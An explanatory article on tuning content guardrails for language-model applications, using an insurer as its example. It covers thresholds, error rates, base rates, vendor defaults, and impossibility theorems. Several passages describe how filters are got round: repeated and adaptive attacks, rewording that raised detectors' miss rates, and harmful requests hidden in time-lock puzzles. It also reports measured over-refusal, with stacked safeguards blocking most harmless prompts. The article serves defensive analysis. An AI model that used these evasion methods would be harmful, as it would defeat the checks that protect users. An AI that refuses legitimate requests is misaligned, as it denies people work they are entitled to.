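# How far tuning content guardrails to a use case reduces the harmful prompts that reach language models

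## What content guardrails are and which parts can be tuned

A content guardrail, or content filter, is software that sits between users and a large language model, the kind of program that answers written requests in ChatGPT. It scores the text going into the model, the text coming out, or both, and blocks text that scores as harmful. The model also has safety training and refuses many harmful requests itself. A company that builds an application on the model can usually adjust the guardrail, which is a separate layer, without changing the model.

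Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer guardrails with their cloud services, and security firms such as Check Point also sell them. The default settings let some malicious prompts through, and the vendors advise customers to adjust the settings to their own application. How much this can achieve depends first on which settings customers can change.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose an insurance company puts an assistant on its website, where customers can ask about home, car and life policies and report claims. When a customer types a question, the application sends it to the input filter. If the filter blocks it, the customer sees a stock message and the model never receives the question. If the filter passes it, the model either answers or declines to, which is called a model refusal. An output filter then checks any answer before the customer sees it.

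Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes this sequence for Google's guardrail product. It recommends separate settings for the two filters because the input filter screens for malicious requests, while the output filter screens for leaked data and harmful or off-brand answers. Microsoft adds two more checkpoints for agents, which are models that act through other software. One checks what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool returns. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

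A filter can also log violations without blocking the text. Model Armor does this in its "Inspect only" mode, and Google Cloud suggests starting there so that the operator can see what a configuration would block before it affects customers.

### From text to score to decision

Most filters score a text separately for each category of content, such as violence or self-harm. Google's filter for its Gemini models estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the text belongs to a category, converts it to one of four levels (negligible, low, medium or high), and compares that level with the threshold the operator has chosen. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives an example of an answer that was blocked only because its probability of being dangerous content was 0.95, which counts as high. It scored 0.11 for hate speech, 0.11 for harassment and 0.23 for sexual content, all negligible.

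The filter blocks text $x$ if $s_c(x) \ge t_c$ for at least one active category $c$, where $s_c(x)$ is the text's score for that category and $t_c$ is the category's threshold. Lowering a threshold can therefore only add to what the filter blocks.

The score measures the detector's confidence in some guardrails and the severity of the content in others. Check Point's *AI Guardrails* warns that its levels express confidence, not how serious the threat is. Google's *Safety settings* makes the same distinction for the Gemini API, noting that "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would find the second sentence more severe. Microsoft's filters grade severity. An operator who tightens a confidence threshold starts blocking texts the classifier is less sure about, and so should expect more mistakes. Tightening a severity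 threshold blocks milder material, which the classifier may have recognised correctly and the operator may not mind. On Microsoft's scale, for example, "low" severity self-harm content includes personal accounts from people who are seeking help.

Scoring scales also differ in how many levels they have. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guardrails in Southeast Asian languages, had to convert the scores of four commercial products to a common range. It reports that Microsoft's service returned whole numbers from 0 to 7, Model Armor 0 to 3, Lakera Guard five named levels, and OpenAI's moderation service any value between 0 and 1. When a scale has only a few levels, an operator cannot set a threshold between two of them, even if the application needs one there.

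### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

The simplest filter is a list of words. *Create your guardrail*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes word filters that block exact matches, such as profanity or competitors' names. A list is predictable, but it gives no score and ignores context. If the insurer put "suicide" on its list, the filter would block every question that mentions the suicide clause in its life policies.

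A trained classifier is usually a fairly small model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a set of such classifiers covering violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The operator chooses what to do with their scores but does not write the category definitions.

The third approach gives a language model written instructions and asks it for a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reproduces a typical instruction, which lists the unsafe categories, adds the conversation, and asks for the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories violated. An operator can add a category by writing a sentence, but has no threshold to adjust because the model returns only a verdict. The approaches overlap. Llama Guard, Meta's filter, is a language model with extra training for filtering. Jev, a decision model,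 returns a probability in answer to a question the developer writes, so the developer can write definitions in plain language and also adjust a threshold.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised filters and the best general-purpose language models both detected 93–96% of plainly harmful requests and answers, and the specialised ones ran about five times faster at the median. On jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around safety measures, the general-purpose models had higher median detection on three of four datasets and a lower median false block rate. However, they were slower, and the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. The choice of filter therefore affects the results even before any tuning. The 93–96% figure calls for some caution because the moderation data left out borderline content,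 which is what an insurer's customers will produce.

### Categories, thresholds and rules at an insurance company

The first part that can be tuned is the set of *categories* the guardrail checks for. The insurer switches on filters for violence, self-harm, harassment and attempts to override the assistant's instructions. Providers restrict some of these choices. Model Armor's filter for child sexual abuse material is always on, and Microsoft's customers need approval to switch off the main harm filters.

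*Thresholds* set the score at which a filter blocks a prompt, and the insurer needs a different one for each category of harm. For example, a widow asks whether her husband's life policy pays out after his suicide, and the filter scores her question 0.55 for self-harm. A claimant asks for help writing a threat to the adjuster who rejected his claim, and the filter scores that request 0.45 for violence. A single threshold of 0.5 blocks the widow's question and passes the threat. A threshold of 0.6 passes both, and 0.4 blocks both. The insurer can allow the question and block the threat only by setting the categories separately, such as 0.7 for self-harm and 0.4 for violence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all allow this, each in its own units.

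These scores are made up, but real ones can be similar. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, ran harmless test questions through Jev. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 for harmfulness, and a question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88. Real prompts can also be harder to separate than those in the invented example, because the scores of malicious and legitimate prompts often overlap within a single category, and then no threshold separates them.

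*Use-specific rules* cover what the standard categories leave out. A third customer asks how to word a claim so that an old dent passes as new damage. This is attempted fraud, but the request might score close to zero for violence, self-harm and harassment. Lowering those thresholds far enough to catch it would block nearly everyone. The insurer needs its own rule against helping with false claims. AWS calls such rules denied topics and gives the example of a banking assistant that should avoid illegal investment advice. Check Point lets its customers describe in plain language what to detect. The insurer could also restrict the assistant to insurance questions and block everything else, harmful or not.

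One of Google Cloud's examples is a support bot that will not discuss competitors. A rule like that may block many prompts without preventing any harm, so the number of prompts blocked after tuning is a poor measure of what tuning achieved.

### Setting names that mislead

An operator who wants the strictest filter has to choose "High" on one platform and "Low" on another.

| Product | Setting that blocks least | Setting that blocks most |
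|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Low | High |
| Google Model Armor | High | Low and above |
| Gemini API | Block few | Block most |
| Microsoft Foundry | High | Low |
| Check Point AI Guardrails | L1 | L4 |

Amazon's settings refer to the strength of the filter. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that "Low" strength blocks only content that the classifier rates harmful with high confidence. Google's and Microsoft's settings refer to the lowest level of content that the filter will block, so "Low" blocks nearly everything.

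Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which filter settings are strictest. *Configure content filters* correctly calls blocking low, medium and high severity content the strictest configuration. Microsoft's page on severity levels defines "Low" as flagging content at low severity and higher, but then contradicts this by labelling it the least restrictive setting. Microsoft also advises customers to start restrictive by beginning with "higher severity thresholds", which, taken literally, means starting with the loosest filter. It is safer to check which severity levels a setting blocks than to rely on its name. Readers of research likewise need to know whose filter a study used before they can interpret a statement such as "we set the filter to high".

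### Counting a filter's errors

A filter can fail by passing a malicious prompt or by blocking a legitimate one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari ran 720 prompts from harmful test sets and 250 harmless prompts through Jev, and blocked those that scored 0.50 or higher.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 698 | 22 | 720 |
| Legitimate prompts | 24 | 226 | 250 |

The *miss rate*, often called the false negative rate, is the share of malicious prompts that the filter passes, here 22/720, or 3.1%. *Recall* is the share of malicious prompts that it blocks, 698/720, or 96.9%. The *false block rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate prompts that it blocks, 24/250, or 9.6%. *Precision* is the share of blocked prompts that were malicious, 698/722, or 96.7%. Precision depends on the mix of prompts. About three quarters of these were malicious, so the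 figure would not carry over to a website where nearly all prompts are legitimate.

*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 698}{2 \times 698 + 24 + 22} = 0.968$$

F1 is convenient for ranking filters but not much use for choosing one. Its formula leaves out the 226 legitimate prompts that passed and gives a miss the same weight as a false block. A hypothetical filter that missed 46 of the malicious prompts and blocked no legitimate ones would have an F1 of 0.967, practically identical to the actual filter's, although its miss rate would be twice as high.

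Actual filters do differ in this way. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark built around models that reason step by step before answering, reports both error rates for 18 guard models. Google's ShieldGemma filters and Llama Guard 2 blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. PolyGuard-8B's error rates on prompts were nearly equal, at 9.6% missed and 9.1% falsely blocked. An operator tuning ShieldGemma therefore has a different balance of errors to correct than one tuning PolyGuard.

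### A prompt that passes is not yet a harm

The 22 malicious prompts that Jev, as configured, did not block are residual harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small language model behind the filter, refused five of them and answered 17. The same experiment therefore yields a figure of 3.1% if one counts every malicious prompt that passed the filter, or 2.4% if one counts only those the model answered.

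The difference also affects how much of the reduction can be credited to the filter. With no filter, the model answered 527 of the 720 malicious prompts and refused 193. Adding the filter reduced the number answered by 510. But the filter blocked 698 prompts, so the model would have refused 188 of them anyway. Both layers also stopped some harmless prompts from legitimate users. Jev blocked 24, and the model refused another three by the automated count.

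Even the count of answered prompts overstates the harm, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any reply that did not look like a refusal as an answer. One of them read a random sample of 40 replies that the unfiltered model had given to malicious prompts and judged 34 harmful and six safe.

Adding an output filter further reduces the number of malicious prompts answered, but it also blocks some replies to harmless questions. In another configuration, the input filter blocked only prompts that scored 0.90 or more, and Jev checked the model's answers to prompts that scored between 0.30 and 0.90. It reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13. Seven of those were replies to malicious prompts, reducing the number of malicious prompts answered from 47 to 40. The other six were replies to harmless questions.

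The two counts can differ much more when the model refuses more. *SoK* (2025), a survey and test of jailbreak defences, counts an attack as successful only if the prompt gets past both the guardrail and the model behind it. A low success rate therefore does not prove that the guardrail caught much, because the model may have refused most of what the guardrail let through.

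## What theory says tuning can and cannot change

Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more malicious prompts and more legitimate ones. How many of each it blocks depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap, which the threshold does not change. New categories and use-specific rules can do more than a new threshold because they give the guardrail another score or another criterion for blocking.

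### The trade-off curve

Suppose a filter gives five malicious prompts the scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and five legitimate prompts 0.75, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks two malicious prompts and no legitimate ones. At 0.5 it blocks four malicious and one legitimate, and at 0.25 it blocks all five malicious and two legitimate. No threshold sorts all ten correctly, because one legitimate prompt scores higher than three of the malicious ones.

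Every threshold therefore gives a pair of numbers, a false block rate and a recall. Plotting all the pairs, with the false block rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical, gives the filter's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. As Provost and Fawcett explain in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, the bottom left corner of the graph represents a filter that never blocks, the top right corner one that blocks everything, and the top left corner a perfect filter. The diagonal from bottom left to top right represents blocking prompts at random. A useful filter's curve lies above the diagonal, and changing the threshold moves the operator along that curve.

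More elaborate processing of the same score does not get around this. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a classical result by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson to guardrails. For any given information about a prompt, each miss rate has a lowest possible false block rate. No rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses only that information can go below it. A filter that uses more information may do better, though Ray adds that this is not guaranteed.

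### Why rare attacks make false blocks expensive

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 (1%) are malicious and 99,000 are legitimate. Its operator compares two thresholds on the same filter.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 8% |
| False block rate | 1% | 13% |
| Malicious prompts that pass | 200 | 80 |
| Legitimate prompts blocked | 990 | 12,870 |
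| Share of blocked prompts that are malicious | 45% | 7% |

The stricter threshold catches 120 more malicious prompts and blocks 11,880 more legitimate ones, or 99 extra false blocks for each extra catch. The filter itself is not especially bad. Both rates moved by 12 percentage points, and the 99 comes entirely from the mix of prompts, since there are 99 legitimate prompts for every malicious one. In general, if the base rate is $\pi$, the false block rate rises by $\Delta f$ and the miss rate falls by $\Delta m$, then

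$$\text{extra false blocks per extra catch} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta m} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With 10% malicious prompts the same change of threshold would cost 9 false blocks per catch, and with 0.1% it would cost 999.

Computer security researchers knew of this problem long before language models existed. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the main limit on an intrusion detector, because intrusions are a small share of what it examines. Axelsson (2000) illustrated this with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

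Test sets tend to hide the effect because they contain so many malicious prompts. With the same error rates but a base rate of 1%, the Jev filter's precision would fall from 96.7% to about 9%. A somewhat higher base rate improves precision considerably. *StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors for rogue AI agents, used a test set in which 8.1% of cases were rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of them with a false alarm rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. A pattern-based detector caught 86%, but its false alarm rate was 78%, so 9% of its alarms were correct.

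Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either. Provost and Fawcett point out that when one case in a thousand is positive, a system that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

### The threshold that costs least

Whether 99 false blocks are too many to pay for one catch depends on what each error costs. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false block. For a prompt with score $s$, let $L(s)$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among malicious prompts than among legitimate ones. Bayes' rule turns this into the odds that the prompt is malicious:

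$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid s)}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid s)} = L(s) \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Passing the prompt costs $C_M \, P(\text{malicious} \mid s)$ on average, and blocking it costs $C_F \, P(\text{legitimate} \mid s)$. Blocking is cheaper when the first amount exceeds the second. Dividing both by $C_M \, P(\text{legitimate} \mid s)$ and substituting the odds gives the rule:

$$\text{block when} \quad L(s) > \frac{C_F}{C_M} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

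The right-hand side is also a slope on the ROC curve. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negative cases for every positive one. If both errors are equally bad, the best operating point is where the curve's slope is 5, a setting that raises few alarms. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best slope falls to 1/5, a setting that raises many more.

In the 100,000-prompt example, the slope between the two thresholds is 1, so the stricter one is better only if a miss is worse than 99 false blocks. If a miss is as bad as 50 false blocks, the errors each day are equivalent to 10,990 false blocks at the looser threshold and 16,870 at the stricter one. If a miss is as bad as 200 false blocks, the totals are 40,990 and 28,870, so the stricter threshold is better.

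The rule can also be written as a probability threshold. If a miss is $\rho$ times as bad as a false block, the operator should block any prompt whose probability of being malicious is at least $1/(1+\rho)$. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies this to filters that keep poisoned documents away from a language model. It uses ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20, which give thresholds of 50%, 17%, 9% and 5%. The paper calls the ratio "a governance input", meaning that somebody has to choose it rather than derive it from test data. It also assigns a penalty to a third option, sending a doubtful case to a reviewer.

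For most of these ratios, the operator blocks many prompts that are probably harmless. That can be the right decision, just as it can be right for a bank to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

A vendor's score is rarely the probability this rule requires. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities on a test set that is half malicious. Elkan's correction for a different base rate amounts to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.99 then means a 50% chance that the prompt is malicious, 0.90 means 8%, and 0.50 means 1%. The correction assumes that malicious and legitimate prompts each look as they did in the test set and differ only in their proportions. That assumption is doubtful for an insurer, whose customers ask about suicide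 clauses far more often than people in a general test set do.

Those questions also show why the rule uses the likelihood ratio instead of the score. If their self-harm scores cluster between 0.55 and 0.65, a score of 0.6 may be less suspicious on that website than a score of 0.5. A threshold that lets these questions through must also let through every prompt with a lower score, whereas a rule that recognises questions about policy terms can allow them and still block lower-scoring prompts.

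### How the use case changes the answer

The same insurer might run three assistants on the same filter. The base rates and costs here are invented.

| Assistant | Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Block when the likelihood ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | 1% | 50 | 2 |
| Internal tool for claims staff | 0.1% | 50 | 20 |
| Public website, able to pay small claims | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

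The staff tool's filter should block a prompt only if its score is at least 20 times as common among malicious prompts as among legitimate ones. The filter for the assistant that pays claims should block a prompt even if its score is several times as common among legitimate prompts as among malicious ones. A single default threshold cannot suit both. In practice, the best thresholds would probably be even further apart, because an assistant that pays out money attracts more fraud, and a larger share of malicious prompts lowers its best threshold further.

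The harm an error does also varies within one application. Turning away a widow who asks about her husband's policy is worse than refusing to write a rude limerick, so a self-harm filter and a harassment filter should have different thresholds even if they are equally accurate. Elkan allows this harm to vary from case to case, as when approving a fraudulent card payment costs the amount of the payment. An assistant that pays claims could likewise apply a stricter threshold to larger ones. Provost and Fawcett add that both the harm from errors and the base rates change over time, as they do in fraud detection, so a threshold that was right when it was set may not stay right.

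The operator also needs enough malicious examples to set the threshold with confidence. Suppose the threshold is the lowest score among $n$ malicious examples. Another malicious prompt of the same kind then has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of scoring lower and passing. With 18 examples that chance is 5.3%, so the operator cannot guarantee a miss rate of 5% unless the filter blocks everything. Ray tested 23 detectors with only 35 malicious instructions, half for setting the threshold and half for checking it. For a target of 5%, the method set every detector to block everything. For a target of 10%, one detector, Google's Gemma-2-9B, blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

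### What changes the curve

When lowering the threshold adds 99 false blocks for each extra malicious prompt caught, an operator has good reason to look for another method. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 malicious prompts are attempts at insurance fraud, which the existing categories miss at any workable threshold. These attempts make up half of the 200 malicious prompts that get through. A new fraud category with a 20% miss rate and a 1% false block rate would catch 80 of them and add at most 990 false blocks, or about 12 for each attempt caught.

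The new category is a second detector with its own errors. If a guardrail blocks a prompt when any of its detectors flags it, the share of harmless prompts it blocks is at least the false block rate of the worst detector and at most the sum of all the detectors' rates. Ten categories with a false block rate of 1% each therefore have a combined rate between 1% and 10%, or about 9.6% if their errors are independent. This is an argument against switching on every category a vendor offers.

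If two detectors look for the same kind of content, what matters is whether they miss the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the chance that both miss a prompt as

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $r$ is the correlation between the misses. Two detectors that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second detector would add nothing. Some correlation is likely, since a prompt that is hard for one classifier is often hard for another.

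Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how false blocks add up. They put seven safeguards around a small open model, Vicuna-7B, and sent it 100 harmless prompts. With one safeguard at a time, the system refused between 8% and 39% of them, and the 8% came from the model's own refusals. Across the seven setups, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once. Independent refusals would have produced 81%, so the safeguards largely blocked the same prompts. But when all seven ran together, the system refused 83%. Two of the safeguards altered how the model produced its answers, and the combination led to refusals that no single safeguard had caused. Filters that only block or pass should not interact this way, but operators of more complicated systems have to test all the safeguards together.

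Retraining changes the curve because it replaces the score. The new classifier may separate the two groups better, but only as far as the text allows. For example, "What do adjusters look for in a staged accident?" could come from a fraudster or from a driver who suspects that someone crashed into her on purpose. A filter that receives only the text must give both people the same score, however well it is trained.

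Context can separate such cases if the detector is able to use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which an agent was about to take the same action on the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from text returned by a tool in the other. The two cases were indistinguishable from the action alone. When given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

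A use-specific rule adds another kind of context, the operator's knowledge of its own customers. Nearly every legitimate question on an insurer's website is about insurance, so a question about synthesising a chemical is much more suspicious there than on a general chatbot, where a question's topic is weak evidence of intent. Refusing such questions on the insurer's site would block almost no legitimate requests. The vendor's classifier can't use this knowledge until the operator writes it down as a rule.

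Provost and Fawcett offer a test of whether an additional detector is worth having. The test uses the convex hull of the existing detectors' curves, which is the tightest boundary around them that never bends inward. If the new detector has no point beyond that boundary, then for every base rate and every weighting of missed harmful prompts against false alarms, some existing setting is at least as good.

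### Repeated attempts

An attacker who is blocked can try again. If each attempt has the same miss rate $q$ and the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Miss rate per attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 4 |
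| 8% | 57% | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 35 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 139 |

Cutting the miss rate to a quarter means an attacker must send about four times as many prompts, on average, before one gets through. This helps against someone who gives up after a few tries but does little against a program that can send thousands of prompts. The share of attackers who succeed also depends on how many prompts each one sends. If the day's 1,000 malicious prompts come from 1,000 people, then at a miss rate of 8% about 80 of them succeed. If they come from 100 people with ten attempts each, about 57 of the 100 succeed. Limiting the number of attempts therefore reduces the share who succeed, as lowering the miss rate does. Suspending accounts after three blocked prompts would cut it from 57% to 22%, at least until the attackers open new accounts.

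Real attempts are not independent. In the simplest case, someone resends a blocked prompt unchanged, and a filter that always gives the same text the same score will block it every time.

The formula is also inaccurate when harmful goals differ in difficulty. Suppose the average miss rate is 8%, but half of all goals have a miss rate of 16% and the other half never get past the filter. Ten attempts then succeed for 41% of goals instead of the 57% the formula gives. If a tenth of goals have a miss rate of 80% and the rest never pass, the figure is only 10%. It falls because more of the attempts go to goals that have already succeeded or never will.

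Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 159 harmful prompts sent repeatedly to leading models. For each prompt, success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts rose much more slowly because a few very hard prompts held it down. In one case they analyse, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Applying the formula to the 50% average predicts 99.9% success within ten attempts, but the correct figure is 91%. Their data cover what models answered, not what a separate guardrail blocked, but the arithmetic is the same.

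Schaeffer and colleagues describe the slow rise as a power law, in which the remaining failures shrink in proportion to a fixed power of the number of attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power instead increases gradually as attempts accumulate. Forecasts from Biroli's model based on 100 attempts held up in tests with 10,000. An operator who fits a simple power law to a short test may therefore underestimate how often a patient attacker will succeed.

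The formula with an average miss rate tends to overstate how often attackers succeed when they vary a prompt blindly, but it can badly understate the success of adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure. If the chance of success starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points with every attempt, ten attempts succeed 69% of the time, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 2%. Attackers can also share a prompt that worked, and it will then work for everyone until the operator changes the filter.

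An adaptive attacker can also change the trade-off curve by writing prompts that score like legitimate ones. When Ray made one predetermined change to the text that 11 detectors read and kept the threshold fixed, the miss rates of eight detectors rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. An operator who picks a threshold from a curve measured on a fixed prompt set is therefore relying on miss rates that hold only for attackers who do not adapt.

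### Why a filter weaker than the model cannot catch everything

So far nothing rules out a filter so good that its curve almost reaches the top left corner. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter of this kind exists. Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. It may query the model during training, but it does not see the model's internal workings.
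- Legitimate prompts are varied, so that there are very many of them.
- The filter must let nearly all legitimate prompts through, since otherwise it could simply block everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve, even with many machines working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist but have not proved it.

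Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that one can alter a model and construct a source of malicious prompts so that the filter cannot tell those prompts from legitimate ones. The harmful request is encoded in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The altered model behaves like an ordinary one on almost all legitimate prompts, so testing it on legitimate prompts would reveal little.

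The filter's ROC curve for these malicious prompts lies almost on the diagonal, which means it can barely tell them from legitimate prompts and blocks nearly the same share of each at every threshold. To catch 92% of the malicious prompts, it would have to block about 92% of the legitimate ones, and no tuning would improve that trade-off.

Ball and colleagues justify the first assumption by noting that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary and would need its own safeguards. But operators sometimes use a filter of comparable size, and the main theorem does not apply in those cases. Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm, but they assume a model that cooperates with the malicious users through a cryptographic key.

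A fourth theorem extends the result to output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model. Its proof constructs both the model and the definition of harm, and neither the model nor the filter can check directly whether an answer is harmful. According to the paper, output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters less for threatening letters than for answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as the paper's example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

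None of these theorems implies a failure rate for filters in use. The main one proves that a model with this weakness can exist, but not that any company's model has it, and it includes no estimate of how often people send such prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour may be "contrived", but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in an attack on Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a fair reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it doesn't help establish whether an insurer's filter misses 2% or 20% of the harmful prompts people send.

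Experiments have not yet settled the question. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that harmful outputs declined as filters used more computation, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harm by keywords, which is too crude a method to be conclusive.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows how little an impossibility result can imply about everyday performance. The result concerns a model that could produce any text. A guard for this model can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action, so every guard for those policies makes infinitely many mistakes.

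Those infinitely many mistakes can still be extremely rare in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It works like a list of the permitted outputs that come up in practice, although no general procedure can produce the list. Real models also have a maximum output length, so a perfect guard exists for them in principle. The theorem of Ball and colleagues concerns whether a filter that exists can run fast enough to be used.

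A low average error rate does not protect against people who search for inputs the filter misjudges. If attackers account for a share $\alpha$ of all uses, succeed with probability $\sigma$ and cause a loss of at least $\lambda$ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however rarely the filter errs for everyone else. If 100 of 100,000 users are attackers who each try once with a 57% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 57.

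Some rules can still be enforced perfectly. An insurer can guarantee that its assistant never issues a payment, because software can intercept every payment command. A filter can also block an exact list of phrases without error. But the insurer cannot guarantee that the assistant never helps with fraud, because whether a text helps with fraud depends on what it means and what someone does with it. For such policies, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate and the pattern of use and kind of attacker for which it should hold.

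## What default settings leave unblocked

An operator who changes no settings may get a filter for several kinds of harmful content or almost no filter, depending on the vendor. In two benchmarks by consulting firms, the guardrails of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at default settings missed as few as 3% of malicious prompts in one test and as many as 67% in the other. The language and choice of the test prompts probably explain more of that gap than the thresholds do.

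### The vendors' defaults

In late 2026 the main cloud products start from these settings:

| Product | Harmful content | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Blocks medium severity and above | On |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Nothing until the operator creates a guardrail; the preset is then Medium | Nothing until the operator creates a guardrail; the preset is then High |
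| Google Model Armor | Only the filter for child sexual abuse material is on | Off until the operator enables it |
| Gemini API, Gemini 2.5 and later | Off, apart from built-in protections against the gravest harms | Off |

Microsoft turns on the most filtering by default. Its default policy covers all the OpenAI models it hosts except Whisper, which transcribes speech, and filters hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and answers at a medium threshold. Microsoft uses the same threshold for text models from other developers, and starts image models at the low threshold, which is stricter.

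A medium threshold is designed to pass low-severity content, including personal accounts from people seeking help, and to block threats of violence. So even without tuning, the insurer's assistant will answer the widow who asks about the suicide clause and block the claimant who wants help threatening an adjuster, if the classifier grades their messages correctly. But no default category covers fraud, so the message from the customer with the old dent gets through even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

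Amazon's customers have no guardrail until they create one, and AWS requires only that it contain at least one filter. The AWS console offers a preset. According to *Control*, a reference page from Turbot, which makes software for managing cloud settings, the preset uses Medium strength for the five categories of harmful content and High for jailbreaks and similar attacks. The preset also selects the "Classic" tier, the older of two sets of detection models.

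The choice of guardrail tier may matter more than the filter strength. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports that the newer "Standard" tier improved recall on prompt attacks by 30% and balanced accuracy by 16%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of legitimate prompts that pass. If these gains are in percentage points, the rise in recall accounts for 15 of the 16 points, so the false block rate must have fallen by about two points, and changing the old filter's threshold could not have reduced both missed attacks and false blocks.

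AWS kept Classic as the default so that existing guardrails would behave as before. AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* has since called Standard the better choice for most uses, so an operator who keeps the default gets the tier that AWS considers weaker. However, Standard can add some delay and may send prompts to data centres in other regions, which some companies' compliance rules forbid.

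Amazon's filter for prompt attacks can also be switched on, at any strength, and still not check for them. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that this happens with two common methods of calling a model unless developers mark which part of the text came from the user. The marks are needed because a developer's own instruction, such as telling the model that it is a banking assistant, looks much like a user's attempt to give the model a new role.

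In Model Armor, one of two Google products with different defaults, the operator creates a template and chooses a level for each content filter. Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* suggests starting with High, the setting that blocks least, for hate speech and harassment, and with Medium for jailbreaks. It advises against the strictest level for general harmful content because that level may block harmless text. Base rates support this advice for a service with few malicious users. However, an operator who follows the High recommendation lets through everything the classifier finds only moderately suspicious for hate speech or harassment.

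In the Gemini API, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. Google cites the models' own safety as the reason and recommends changing the settings only if an application consistently needs it. Some protections always stay on. *Understand and configure safety settings*, from Google's app development platform Firebase, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover. For other harms, a test of these models at default settings measures how often the model itself refuses, because the adjustable filters are off.

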